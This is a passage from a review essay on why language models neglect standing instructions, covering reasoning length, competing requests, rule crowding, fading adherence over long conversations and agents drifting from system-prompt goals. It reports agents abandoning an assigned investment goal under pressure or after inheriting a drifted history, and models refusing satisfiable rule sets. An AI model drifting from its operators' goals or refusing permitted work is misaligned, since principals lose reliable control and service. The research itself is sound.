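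Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, found a similar pattern when the rules applied to the reasoning itself, such as a rule to reason in French or without commas. They tested six models on questions from five sources. Every model tended to follow the rules more often on the sources where it answered more questions correctly, with an average correlation of .78. The correlation stayed positive when the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning, so harder questions may reduce rule-following in ways that longer reasoning doesn't explain. But each correlation is based on only five data points, and the models followed the rules in just 15.6% of cases overall.

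The length of a model's reasoning seems to matter by itself. Fu and colleagues made a small model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the less the model followed its instructions, even though the problems were the same primary-school sums throughout. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that, in tests of 15 models, getting a model to reason explicitly before it answers can also lower its adherence, even though the task is no harder.

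If this applies to the pharmacy's assistant, the hay fever question is risky partly because it needs a long answer. A hard question with a one-line answer might be less likely to make the assistant drop its instructions, at least if it does not reason at length first.

### A second request at the moment of the cue

In these experiments, the rule is in force for the whole task. Zhang and colleagues instead added work at the moment the model should act. They compared the plain scenarios in TriggerBench with versions in which an unrelated request follows the cue. For example, the user who is still sharing their screen says they are about to open their banking portal, then asks how long a rent payment takes to clear. The extra question is easy, so this tests the effect of a competing request more than the effect of difficulty.

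These are the shares of scenarios in which the model gave the reminder, in conversations of about 2,500 tokens:

| Model | Cue alone | Cue with another request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 92.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% |

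The drops are much larger than most of Mittal's. They are also easier to interpret, because the conversation and the cue are identical in both versions. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's drop from 25 points to 7. It helped less in conversations of 40,000 tokens, where the extra request lowered the model's share from 92.6% to 78.3% even with high reasoning effort.

Adding another request after the cue reduced reminders even when users had asked for them, so an assumption that users would rather have an answer cannot fully explain the model's silence. When users had explicitly asked for a reminder, GPT-4.1 gave about 93% of the reminders after the cue alone and 67% when another request followed, averaged over 440 scenarios. When they had not, the figures were about 75% and 40%.

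But the model's priorities clearly matter too. On a sample of 100 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to stay silent unless a reminder was absolutely necessary and warned that false alarms would be heavily penalised. Its reminder rate fell only from 99% to 95% when the cue stood alone, but from 92% to 57% when another request followed. GPT-4o's rate with the extra request rose from 19% to 65% when the prompt told it to be extremely vigilant. A few sentences about when to interrupt should not make this much difference if the extra request simply used up a fixed capacity.

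### Hard mathematics before the cue

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues placed the demanding work earlier, between the user's remark and the cue. They paired each of 100 scenarios with each of 30 AIME problems, giving 3,000 combinations. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had to solve the problem and could use up to 115,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers altered the chat format so that all this reasoning stayed in the context.

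The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the problems on which it used the least reasoning, around 3,000 tokens, but only about 40% of the time after those on which it used around 50,000. The rate fell by roughly nine percentage points each time the reasoning length doubled. Across the 30 problems, the share of reminders given correlated at −.91 with the logarithm of the reasoning length.

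The researchers then asked whether difficulty mattered apart from the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning took 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder in 47.1% of the 272 cases where it solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 cases where it failed. They call the difference statistically robust and conclude that failed attempts leave the model with less spare reasoning capacity.

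The numbers do not support that description. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about .07 even when it treats every case as independent, although many cases share the same mathematics problem. The range is also wide enough that the failed attempts could have been longer on average. For this model, the effect of length is well supported, but an additional effect of difficulty is only a possibility.

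This effect may come from delay rather than load. When the cue arrives, the model has finished the mathematics and has nothing else to do, but tens of thousands of tokens separate the cue from the remark. The effect may also be weaker in everyday use if a chat system removes earlier reasoning from the context, which the researchers had to prevent.

### When the rule harms the task

People who have an intention in mind often work more slowly on their ongoing task. Mittal reports a counterpart in models, which solved fewer problems when they also had a formatting rule to follow. The most striking figure is for o4-mini, whose accuracy in arithmetic fell from 93% to 27%. But that figure compares different tasks:

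| Arithmetic task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no rule | 93.3% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| One problem with a rule | 85.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Three problems with a rule | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Five problems with a rule | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

The 93% is for single problems without a rule, and the 27% is for chains of three problems with a rule. The study gives no figure for chains without a rule, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the rule and how much from having three problems to solve. Oddly, o4-mini also did twice as well with five problems as with three. If the rule used up the model's capacity for arithmetic, five problems should have been at least as hard.

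The way Mittal collected and scored the replies may have contributed. No reply could exceed 2,048 tokens, and for o4-mini this limit also covers the hidden reasoning it does before answering. A reply that reached the limit before giving the last answer would count as wrong, though this would not explain why results were better with five problems than with three. The scoring program also took the last number in the reply as the answer, so it could mark a correct solution wrong if a postscript contained a number.

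In the remaining comparison, for single problems, the rule lowered accuracy by 7 points for o4-mini, 3 for DeepSeek and 11 for Llama. The losses were 6 to 10 points on the exam questions and under 1 point on trivia. Some of the loss on exam questions may again come from the scoring. If a reply did not state its answer in the usual form, the program looked for the first capital letter from A to D, which is unreliable when the rule requires a reply in all capitals or all lower case.

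Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, ran a better-controlled test. They gave each model problems without any rules and kept the ones it solved. From each successful answer, they extracted five properties, such as its length, its method and a word it contained, then gave the model the same problem again with those properties as rules. Since its earlier answer already satisfied the rules, the model had shown that it could meet them while solving the problem.

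All 21 models failed some of the problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, again solving 96.7% of its mathematics problems, 92.6% of its programming tasks and 85.0% of its questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1-mini again solved 94.3% of its mathematics problems but only 50.8% of its programming tasks.

Rules account for only part of this loss. When Qi and colleagues made mathematics problems longer by rewording them, without adding rules, six models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of the problems they had solved before. When rules were added instead, the same models solved between 86.5% and 91.3%. The rules themselves therefore lowered the results by about 3 to 8 points. There was no such control for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its loss of 3.3 points in mathematics is no larger than the loss some models showed from rewording alone.

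The rules may also have been harder to follow than they look. Writing to a limit of 143 words is a task in itself, even though an answer that happens to be that long meets the limit without effort. Some failures were correct solutions that the scoring program rejected because of their form, such as an answer without its unit.

Reasoning models show the same tendency. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, 21 of the 23 models solved fewer mathematics problems when rules were attached. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 72.6% to 70.0%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's fell from 71.2% to 54.1%. The researchers compared difficulty levels for four models, and the relative loss was larger on primary-school problems than on the AIME. If a shortage of capacity were the cause, the loss should have been larger on the AIME, because harder problems leave less capacity for following the rules.

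Qi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes attend to the rules too much. In seven models, the attention heads gave more weight to the rules during failed solutions than during successful ones, especially towards the end. This is only a correlation, and a model might attend more to the rules because its solution is already going wrong.

Some instructions don't reduce a model's accuracy on its main task. In the AIME experiment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 88.8% of the problems when the conversation contained a remark it would need later and 90.7% when it did not, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Unlike a rule about length or format, which applies to every line the model writes, the remark placed no demands on the solution.

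### Is this the same kind of load?

Mittal writes that the results replicate a classic human finding that demanding work makes people forget their intentions, but the human evidence is mixed. Some kinds of demanding work made people miss more targets, while others had no significant effect. How demanding the work is at the moment of action seems to matter even less for goal neglect.

Researchers also use "load" for different things. In Kutomanov's review, it covers the number of instructions, their complexity, the length of the text, a parallel task and the length of a conversation. The experiments in this section changed four things, each of which has a rough human counterpart:

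| What changed | Effect on models | Nearest human experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A second job in the same reply | Adherence fell by 1 to 20 points | Listening for digits while sorting badges: no effect found |
| A harder problem under the same rule | Adherence fell, partly because of longer reasoning | Matching letters three places back instead of two: no significant effect |
| Another request along with the cue | Reminders fell by 7 to 41 points in the models listed above | Breaking off fast work to recall a complicated action: more wrong or missing key presses |
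| Long work before the cue | Reminders fell from about 76% to 40% | A longer wait within the ongoing task: fewer responses |

The closest match between models and people is in the last row, which concerns delay as much as load. In the first two rows, the models did worse in conditions that had no clear effect on people.

This may be partly because people and models work differently. A busy person has to divide limited attention within the same few seconds, and can often protect one task by slowing down on another. A standard transformer passes every token through the same layers, whether it is writing a trivia answer or a proof, and is under no time pressure. A hard problem changes what the model is representing when it reaches the closing line and, above all, how much text it has written by then, rather than leaving less time for that line. This makes the effect of a task's difficulty hard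 to separate from the effect of a long context.

A cleaner test would use easy and hard problems whose answers have the same length and form, with a rule that explicitly covers the whole reply. It would also include each task without the rule and a recall probe, which Mittal did not use. The choice of models matters too. All three of Mittal's are much older than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and Kutomanov's October 2026 history of such experiments describes Mittal's work but mentions no replication. The small drop for GPT-5.2 in TriggerBench suggests that newer models can handle a second request much better when they reason first, but that result depended heavily on the system prompt's instructions about interrupting.

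## Do additional rules crowd out the others?

Adding rules is among the ways of loading a task most clearly linked to goal neglect in people. Participants who learned rules they never needed were more likely to neglect the ones they did need, although a later attempt to find the same effect in the letter-monitoring task failed. If models resemble people in this respect, each new rule in a prompt should make a model less likely to follow the existing ones.

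Suppose the pharmacy gives its assistant nine more rules besides the closing line. More replies will break at least one rule because there are more rules to break. Crowding occurs only if the assistant omits the closing line more often than it did when that was the only rule. Many studies report only joint adherence, the share of outputs that satisfy all of several instructions, which falls as rules are added even without crowding.

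### Up to 500 required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) describes the largest test of this kind, IFScale. The researchers asked 20 models to write a business report that included certain words, such as "accountability", and counted each word as one instruction. The number of required words rose from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, with five random sets at each step. A program checked for the words, and the researchers repeated the request if a model refused, merely listed the words or wrote an incoherent report.

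The score was the share of instructions followed, so adding instructions does not in itself lower it. It still fell as the list grew, and the best model included only 68% of the words when given 500. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, included almost every word until the list reached 150 or more, then got worse and varied more between runs. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, dropped steeply at first and then levelled off at between 7 and 15%.

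Jaroslawicz and colleagues also distinguished words that a model left out from words it altered, such as by writing "accountable" instead of "accountability". With short lists, many models made both errors about equally often. With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it altered, while alterations still made up a larger share of the errors by o3 and o4-mini. Leaving a word out looks more like goal neglect than altering it does, because the output shows no attempt to follow the instruction.

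In short lists, a word's position hardly mattered. When lists had 150 to 200 words, models were clearly more likely to miss words from the last third than from the first, but beyond 300 words this difference shrank again. People, by contrast, neglected the last rule least in Duncan's five-rule tasks.

An important limitation of IFScale as a test of crowding is that all the required words have to fit into one coherent text. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a required one. A model may then leave out a word because it can't find a place for it, even if it has kept track of the instruction. The models tested are also old, and the best of them have had several generations of successors.

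### What the arithmetic predicts

With smaller sets of more varied rules, joint adherence needs a baseline. If each rule succeeds with probability p, and success on one has no bearing on the others, then for N rules:

joint adherence = p^N

If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all ten in only about 60% of replies. Crowding is a possible explanation only if the share of replies that follow every rule falls faster than this as rules are added.

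Mittal tested whether models follow several formatting rules at once in an experiment separate from the one with added tasks. It used 11 of the 15 kinds of rule, leaving out those that obviously clash, and put one, two, three or five in each prompt. Half the prompts ended with a reminder, and the published figures average over both halves. Without any arithmetic problems, o4-mini followed all three rules in 97.4% of replies. If it followed each rule independently and equally often, that works out to about 99.1% per rule and about 96% for all five together. It actually followed all five in 55% of replies.

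| Model | Three rules, observed | Five rules, predicted | Five rules, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 96% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 92% | 95.0% |

For joint adherence to drop to 55%, o4-mini's average success on each rule would have to fall from 99.1% to 88.7%. This could happen because the extra rules crowded out the first three or because the extra rules were harder. If o4-mini followed each of the two extra rules 75% of the time, joint adherence would fall from 97.4% to 55% with no change in how often it followed the first three.

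The experiment was also small, with a single run of 10 prompts for each combination of conditions, so one awkward set of rules could shift a result considerably. DeepSeek followed both rules in 85% of replies when given two, but followed all three in 100% when given three, which is hard to explain except by chance or by differences between the rules. Llama showed no sign of crowding when the prompt included no arithmetic. When three arithmetic problems were added, the share of its replies that followed all five rules fell from 95% to 75%, and o4-mini's fell from 55% to 32.5%.

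*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) provides enough data for a better calculation. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and each figure is based on 160 replies. The predictions below assume that the success rate per rule stays at its 10-rule level, so doubling the number of rules should square joint adherence, and quadrupling the number should raise it to the fourth power.

| Model | 10 rules, observed | 20 rules, predicted | 20 rules, observed | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, observed |
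|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 88% | 75.0% | 77% | 23.8% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 84% | 82.5% | 71% | 31.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 72% | 59.4% | 52% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 53% | 45.0% | 28% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35% | 35.0% | 12% | 9.4% |

Four of the models did much worse with 40 rules than the arithmetic predicts. With 80 rules, almost no reply from any model was perfect, although the prediction for Claude Sonnet 5 is still 60%. Only Qwen 27B stayed close to its predictions.

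Here, too, the mix of rules changes with their number. Every prompt had the same five rules, about the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words, which Eliav considers easier. The average rule therefore became easier as prompts grew, which should have made the predictions of joint adherence too low, but joint adherence still fell faster than predicted.

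Eliav also checked the five constant rules separately and found the same collapse by 80 rules. This is better evidence of crowding than Mittal's, because these five rules did not change. But a length limit is harder to keep when the essay must also include dozens of specific words, so at least some of the collapse may come from the harder task rather than from the model losing track of the rules.

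### Failures can be independent even when rules are not

Some experiments measure both joint adherence and the success rate of individual rules, so they can show how much of the decline in joint adherence comes from models following each rule less often. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed a single rule in 94% of cases. With ten rules, it followed each in 85% of cases on average, but all ten together in only 21% of replies. If the rate for each rule had stayed at 94%, joint adherence would have been about 54%. At 85%, it would be about 20%, close to the actual result. Somewhat more than half of the decline from 94% to 21% would therefore have occurred even if GPT-4o had followed each rule as often as before, and the rest comes from lower success on each rule.

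A much larger experiment found the same combination. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules of 36 kinds, and programs checked the results. The average success rate on each rule closely followed

success rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of rules. Each additional rule thus lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5 did best and still followed every rule in at least half of its replies with six rules, but not with seven. For 12 of the 15 models, joint adherence was below half with three rules or fewer.

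Vasileva found that failures within a reply were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of +.067 between pairs of rules. She concludes that failures accumulate without the rules interfering with each other. But if additional rules had no effect on the others, the average success rate should have stayed at 72%. The correlation measures whether two rules in the same prompt tend to fail in the same replies, not whether each would have done better without the other. If a longer list made every rule slightly more likely to fail, failures could remain unrelated even though the rules were crowding each other out.

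Part of the decline has other causes. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a set of rules that was possible to satisfy, about half the time they had refused to answer, which isn't neglect. Some models also reached their output limit. When Vasileva allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro longer outputs, each additional rule reduced its success rate by about 12% instead of 27%.

In another test, Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and found that the failures were not random. The models tended to fail the same prompts again, so the extra attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as they would have if every attempt had an independent chance of success. Asking models to plan their answer first made no consistent difference, and neither did a rule's position in the list.

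Vasileva notes that models stop following rules reliably when given more than five or six, which is close to estimates of how many items people can hold in short-term memory, though she does not claim that the two limits share a mechanism. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the limit for models depends on which rules the test uses and how it defines "reliable". For example, o3 could follow 150 instructions almost perfectly when each one asked only for a particular word.

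### When one rule makes another harder

Most of these rules apply to the same piece of text, so a new rule can make an old one harder to follow. In a programming example from Kutomanov's review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when this was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five other rules about style. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 99% to 20%. It isn't clear whether the models lost track of the rule or whether all six were too hard to follow together.

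Some rules can't be followed together. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models on random sets of up to 20 rules from a pool of 22, including sets with contradictory rules. For example, a reply in the data format JSON can't satisfy nine of the other rules, several of which require headings. The models followed a single rule about 96% of the time. With 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

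No model could have followed all 20 rules. A set of 20 leaves out only two rules from the pool, which never removes every contradiction, so every reply must break at least two rules. A model can break many more if it makes an unlucky choice. In one reply under eight rules, GPT-5-mini followed the rule to write valid JSON and thereby broke four others. Anyone who saw only the score might think the model had forgotten half of its instructions.

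Anand and Chattaraj also tested the rules in pairs, comparing how often models followed both rules with what their success rates on each rule alone predicted. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26 of the 216 satisfiable pairs did significantly worse than predicted, while 42 did better. GPT-5-mini had 23 pairs that did significantly worse, the fewest of the three models, but its adherence fell the most. Conflicts between two rules therefore don't explain its decline well, and a more general crowding effect remains possible.

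Kutomanov's own experiment isolates that effect by using rules that can't interfere with each other. The model receives a text of random words and a list of replacements to make, such as replacing "lake" with "stone". Each rule affects only its own word and is no harder to apply when there are others. Kutomanov gave 2,958 of these tasks, each with up to 256 rules, to GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024.

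Longer lists made the model less accurate, even after allowing for the length of the text and other factors. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. If the model made 99% of its replacements correctly with one rule, it would make about 98.5% correctly with two and 83% with 128, other things being equal. This is good evidence of crowding, because no rule makes another harder to satisfy.

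How often the model had to apply the rules mattered more than how many rules it was given. With eight rules and a text that contained only eight different words, every word needed replacing, and the model got about half of the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got almost all of the replacements right, even though the text was longer. But when Duncan's group compared the same two factors in people, the instructions people had received mattered more than how much they had to do at the time.

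### Rules that do not apply

All of Kutomanov's rules were in use, unlike the extra rule in Duncan's feature-match task. The closest equivalent of that task for models is a test of tax calculations in *RuleArena* (2024). The researchers added tax forms that contained only zeros, so the rules for those forms could not change the result. Every model tested became significantly less accurate. Adding the same amount of meaningless text instead hardly changed accuracy, so the length of the prompt was not the main problem.

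However, the models had to infer that the additional rules made no difference, so they may have made mistakes with the extra forms without neglecting any relevant rule. In Duncan's task, the participants knew which rule they could ignore, and the researchers could see which other rule they failed to follow.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares how models apply a rule on its own and alongside other rules. The models only had to judge whether others had broken the rules, which came from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Across 500 scenarios, models were less likely to report a violation of a given rule when the prompt contained all 57 rules than when they judged that rule alone. The models didn't have to satisfy all the rules in one answer, which removes one of the main problems with the writing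 tests. But fewer reported violations could also mean fewer false alarms, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models overlooked anything.

No published study appears to have run Duncan's design on a language model by giving it extra rules and telling it that they would not apply. The pharmacy's assistant could serve as a test case. It would answer the same customer questions under four versions of its instructions, and only the closing line would count towards the score:

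| Added to the closing-line rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| Ten rules about deliveries, and a note that no deliveries will come up | Effect of unused rules |
| A description of deliveries of the same length, without rules | Effect of longer instructions |
| Ten rules about answers to customers | Effect of rules in use |

If models resemble Duncan's participants, they should omit the closing line more often when given the unused rules than when given the description of the same length. Asking the model for the closing line in a copy of each conversation would check whether it could still state it. Duncan's participants also practised the extra rule, so another version could include worked examples of the delivery rules.

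The questions would have to be hard enough that the model occasionally omits the line. If it always includes the line, the test can't measure improvement and may miss a small effect. By the usual standards of statistical power, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 700 replies for each version, and they should come from many different questions.

If unused rules prove harmful, a system could filter them out. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a model checks whether the input meets each rule's condition. The model isn't shown what the rule requires, so it can't select a rule merely because its advice looks useful. Running the same questions without the delivery rules would test whether filtering preserves the closing line better than a note saying that those rules don't apply.

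### Does grouping the rules help?

In people, additional rules harmed other rules in the same sub-task more than those in a different one. Anand and Chattaraj tried a related approach, sorting their rules into types such as length, format and content. With 20 rules, sorting alone raised adherence by only one percentage point for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lowered it from 63% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

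They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the instructions. It grouped the rules, merged those that overlapped, specified which should take priority in a conflict, and added a request to check every rule before finishing. The rewrite raised average adherence across sets of 8 to 20 rules by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini, but had no reliable effect on Claude Sonnet itself. Since grouping alone had so little effect, the benefit probably came from the other changes.

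We can't learn much about sub-tasks from either result, because all the rules applied to the same answer. In Bhandari and Duncan's experiments, the rules for vehicles and the rules for books never applied to the same display. A test could reproduce this separation by giving the pharmacy's assistant customer questions and delivery notices in random order, with one easily overlooked exception for each. For example, the assistant might have to leave out the closing line when a customer asks about opening hours, and mark a delivery as urgent if it contains insulin.

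Half of the prompts would add several rules about customer questions, and the other half would add the same number about deliveries, so only the rules' place in the task would differ. If grouping protects rules in models as it does in people, the assistant should miss the insulin exception more often when the additional rules are about deliveries. Each message should first go to a fresh copy of the assistant, so earlier replies can't influence the result. Sending the same messages in one continuous conversation would then test whether the assistant, like the participants who did worst, keeps repeating an early mistake.

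## Does adherence fade over a long conversation?

In most experiments so far, language models follow a standing instruction less often as a conversation goes on, although some recent models hardly decline. The cause is harder to establish because several things change together. By a customer's twentieth question, the pharmacy's closing-line rule is further back in the context, and there is more text of every kind. The assistant may have left the line out of some earlier replies, and it can now copy those replies. The customer may also have asked for something that conflicts with the rule, such as shorter answers.

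### The first measurements

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be full of joy. To measure adherence at each round, the researchers returned to that point in the transcript and replaced the partner's message with a fixed test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then checked the answer. Because the question was the same at every round, a fall in the score could not be due to harder questions later on.

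The main test averaged results over 200 eight-round conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B. Adherence fell significantly within those eight rounds. The chatbot also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suggested that attention decay caused the loss of adherence. In one attention head of a smaller model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have declined smoothly. They offered this explanation only as a hypothesis, because attention and adherence can fall together without one causing the other.

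### Fifty turns

These chatbots are now several generations old, but later models show the same tendency. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, extended the test to 50 turns. They collected 1,446 rules about form and style from real conversations, leaving out those that models tend to follow without being asked. Eleven models then answered everyday questions from 200 simulated users, and another model judged whether each reply followed every rule in force. The table gives the fall in accuracy between the first turn and the last:

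| How the rules arrived | Average of all models | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | 11 to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the fading, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three, which are harder to follow together. But spreading the rules out also seemed to reduce accuracy. When the additional rules came five turns apart, accuracy fell as soon as the third arrived, to below that of conversations that had all three from the start.

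Some of the decline may have occurred because the rule was no longer in the model's input. When a conversation outgrew the context window, the researchers kept only the most recent part, which might not include the rule. But this can't explain the last row of the table, because every rule in force there was at most 15 turns old.

*IHBench* (2026) tests whether voice agents do what a caller needs after an interruption, which is broader than adherence to a single rule. Success became less likely with each turn for 24 of 26 model configurations. The average slope was −0.030 per turn on the log-odds scale, so an agent that succeeded 80% of the time would succeed about 75% of the time ten turns later. For models with publicly available weights, the average slope was −0.053, which would lower 80% to about 70% over the same ten turns. GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5 showed no decline.

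### A steady decline or an early drop?

Average adherence can fall gradually even if the model stops following a rule suddenly in each conversation. For example, if it stopped for good in one more of 50 conversations at each turn, average adherence would fall in a straight line.

Kruthof looked at the timing more closely in the experiment with research briefs, where users kept asking for improvements. The share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that did not fully meet the brief rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth, so most of the increase followed the first request for a change. With the same requests, GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%.

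Dongre and colleagues (2025), whose work Kruthof discusses, also found that drift levels off. They measured drift as how far a model's word probabilities moved from those of a reference that kept to the goal. Drift doesn't seem to level off in every case, since Canaverde and colleagues report a consistent decline over 50 turns.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found that when users reveal a task piece by piece, models that take a wrong turn fail to recover, and that answers grow longer as the conversation continues. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), answers instead shrank from 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth. Accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, as expected when the model learns more about the question, but then fell to 26% by the tenth. Harder questions may have taken more attempts,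 which could explain some of that fall.

These experiments are relevant because a wrong answer stays in the context, where the model can keep building on it. They do not measure fading adherence, because the model does not have the full instruction at the start.

### Agents that drift from their goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied the same problem in agents that manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then push the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ever telling it to change. The main score compares each run with one that has no such pressure:

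drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share invested in line with it under pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted under a plain system prompt. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Describing the goal in the prompt as the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

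That prompt was less effective when agents first pursued profit as a temporary goal and then had to return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep high-emission stocks they already held than to buy new ones.

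This is not clearly a case of knowing a goal and failing to act on it. When the researchers asked the agents at the end which goal they were following, GPT-4o mini named something closer to the competing goal in most runs. But it might still have been able to state the goal it had originally received, which the researchers did not ask about.

Newer models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted during 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude generally recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1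 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

The takeover test used the history from a single GPT-4o mini run, so other histories might give different results. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the agent's budget included stocks it already held, so some of the apparent drift was probably a misunderstanding of the budget.

### How to separate the causes

Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance by replacing the temporary phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. The system prompt was then just as far back, but the context contained no examples of the agent pursuing profit. Drift was much lower in every case except Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell stocks. Distance alone therefore explains little of the drift in this simulation.

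However, a repeated token may be unusually easy to ignore. In TriggerBench, inserting varied but unrelated dialogue made GPT-4o miss more reminders, even though the dialogue contained no lapses for it to copy. The inserted dialogue increases both distance and the volume of text, so their effects can't be separated.

The solution is to vary how much text comes before the instruction as well as after it. Canaverde and colleagues did this by replacing one rule with another every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so a long history does not much hinder a model from following a new rule. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, perhaps because the context was full of replies that obeyed earlier rules.

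Another approach, described in *DIAL* (2026), strengthens a requested feature at every token the model writes, so that the request is never far back in the text. Its effect still weakened over a ten-turn conversation. The researchers had trained the method only on single replies, and training it on longer conversations reduced the decline, so unfamiliar input may have caused part of it.

To test whether models copy their own lapses, researchers have to change the earlier replies without changing the instruction. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's side of the temporary phase with random strings. Agents drifted more when their context contained more of these strings, and the models that had drifted most in the original simulation tended to be the most susceptible. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive. The takeover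 experiment by Menon and colleagues is more persuasive, because models that kept to the goal in their own runs stopped following it when they inherited a bad history.

Earlier replies that follow an instruction seem to help later adherence as much as replies that break it harm it. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, gave models earlier replies that researchers had checked for compliance. The models followed the instructions just as well in longer dialogues, and sometimes better. This is hard to explain if distance from the instruction is the main cause of fading, since that distance grows just as much when every reply complies.

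Competing requests reduce adherence even when the number of turns is the same. In Kruthof's experiment, adherence was about 0.33 points higher on a four-point scale when users wrote only "Continue" than when they demanded improvements. Neither of the two models that Kruthof followed turn by turn showed a sudden drop. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window, so distance is an unlikely explanation. Similarly, *IHDec* (2026) reports that models followed the system prompt least when users had directly contradicted it twice over several turns.

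Resisting a competing instruction and resisting a bad example may be separate abilities. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it readily drifted when continuing conversations in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user when the two conflicted, but it was less prone to drift in some of the other tests.

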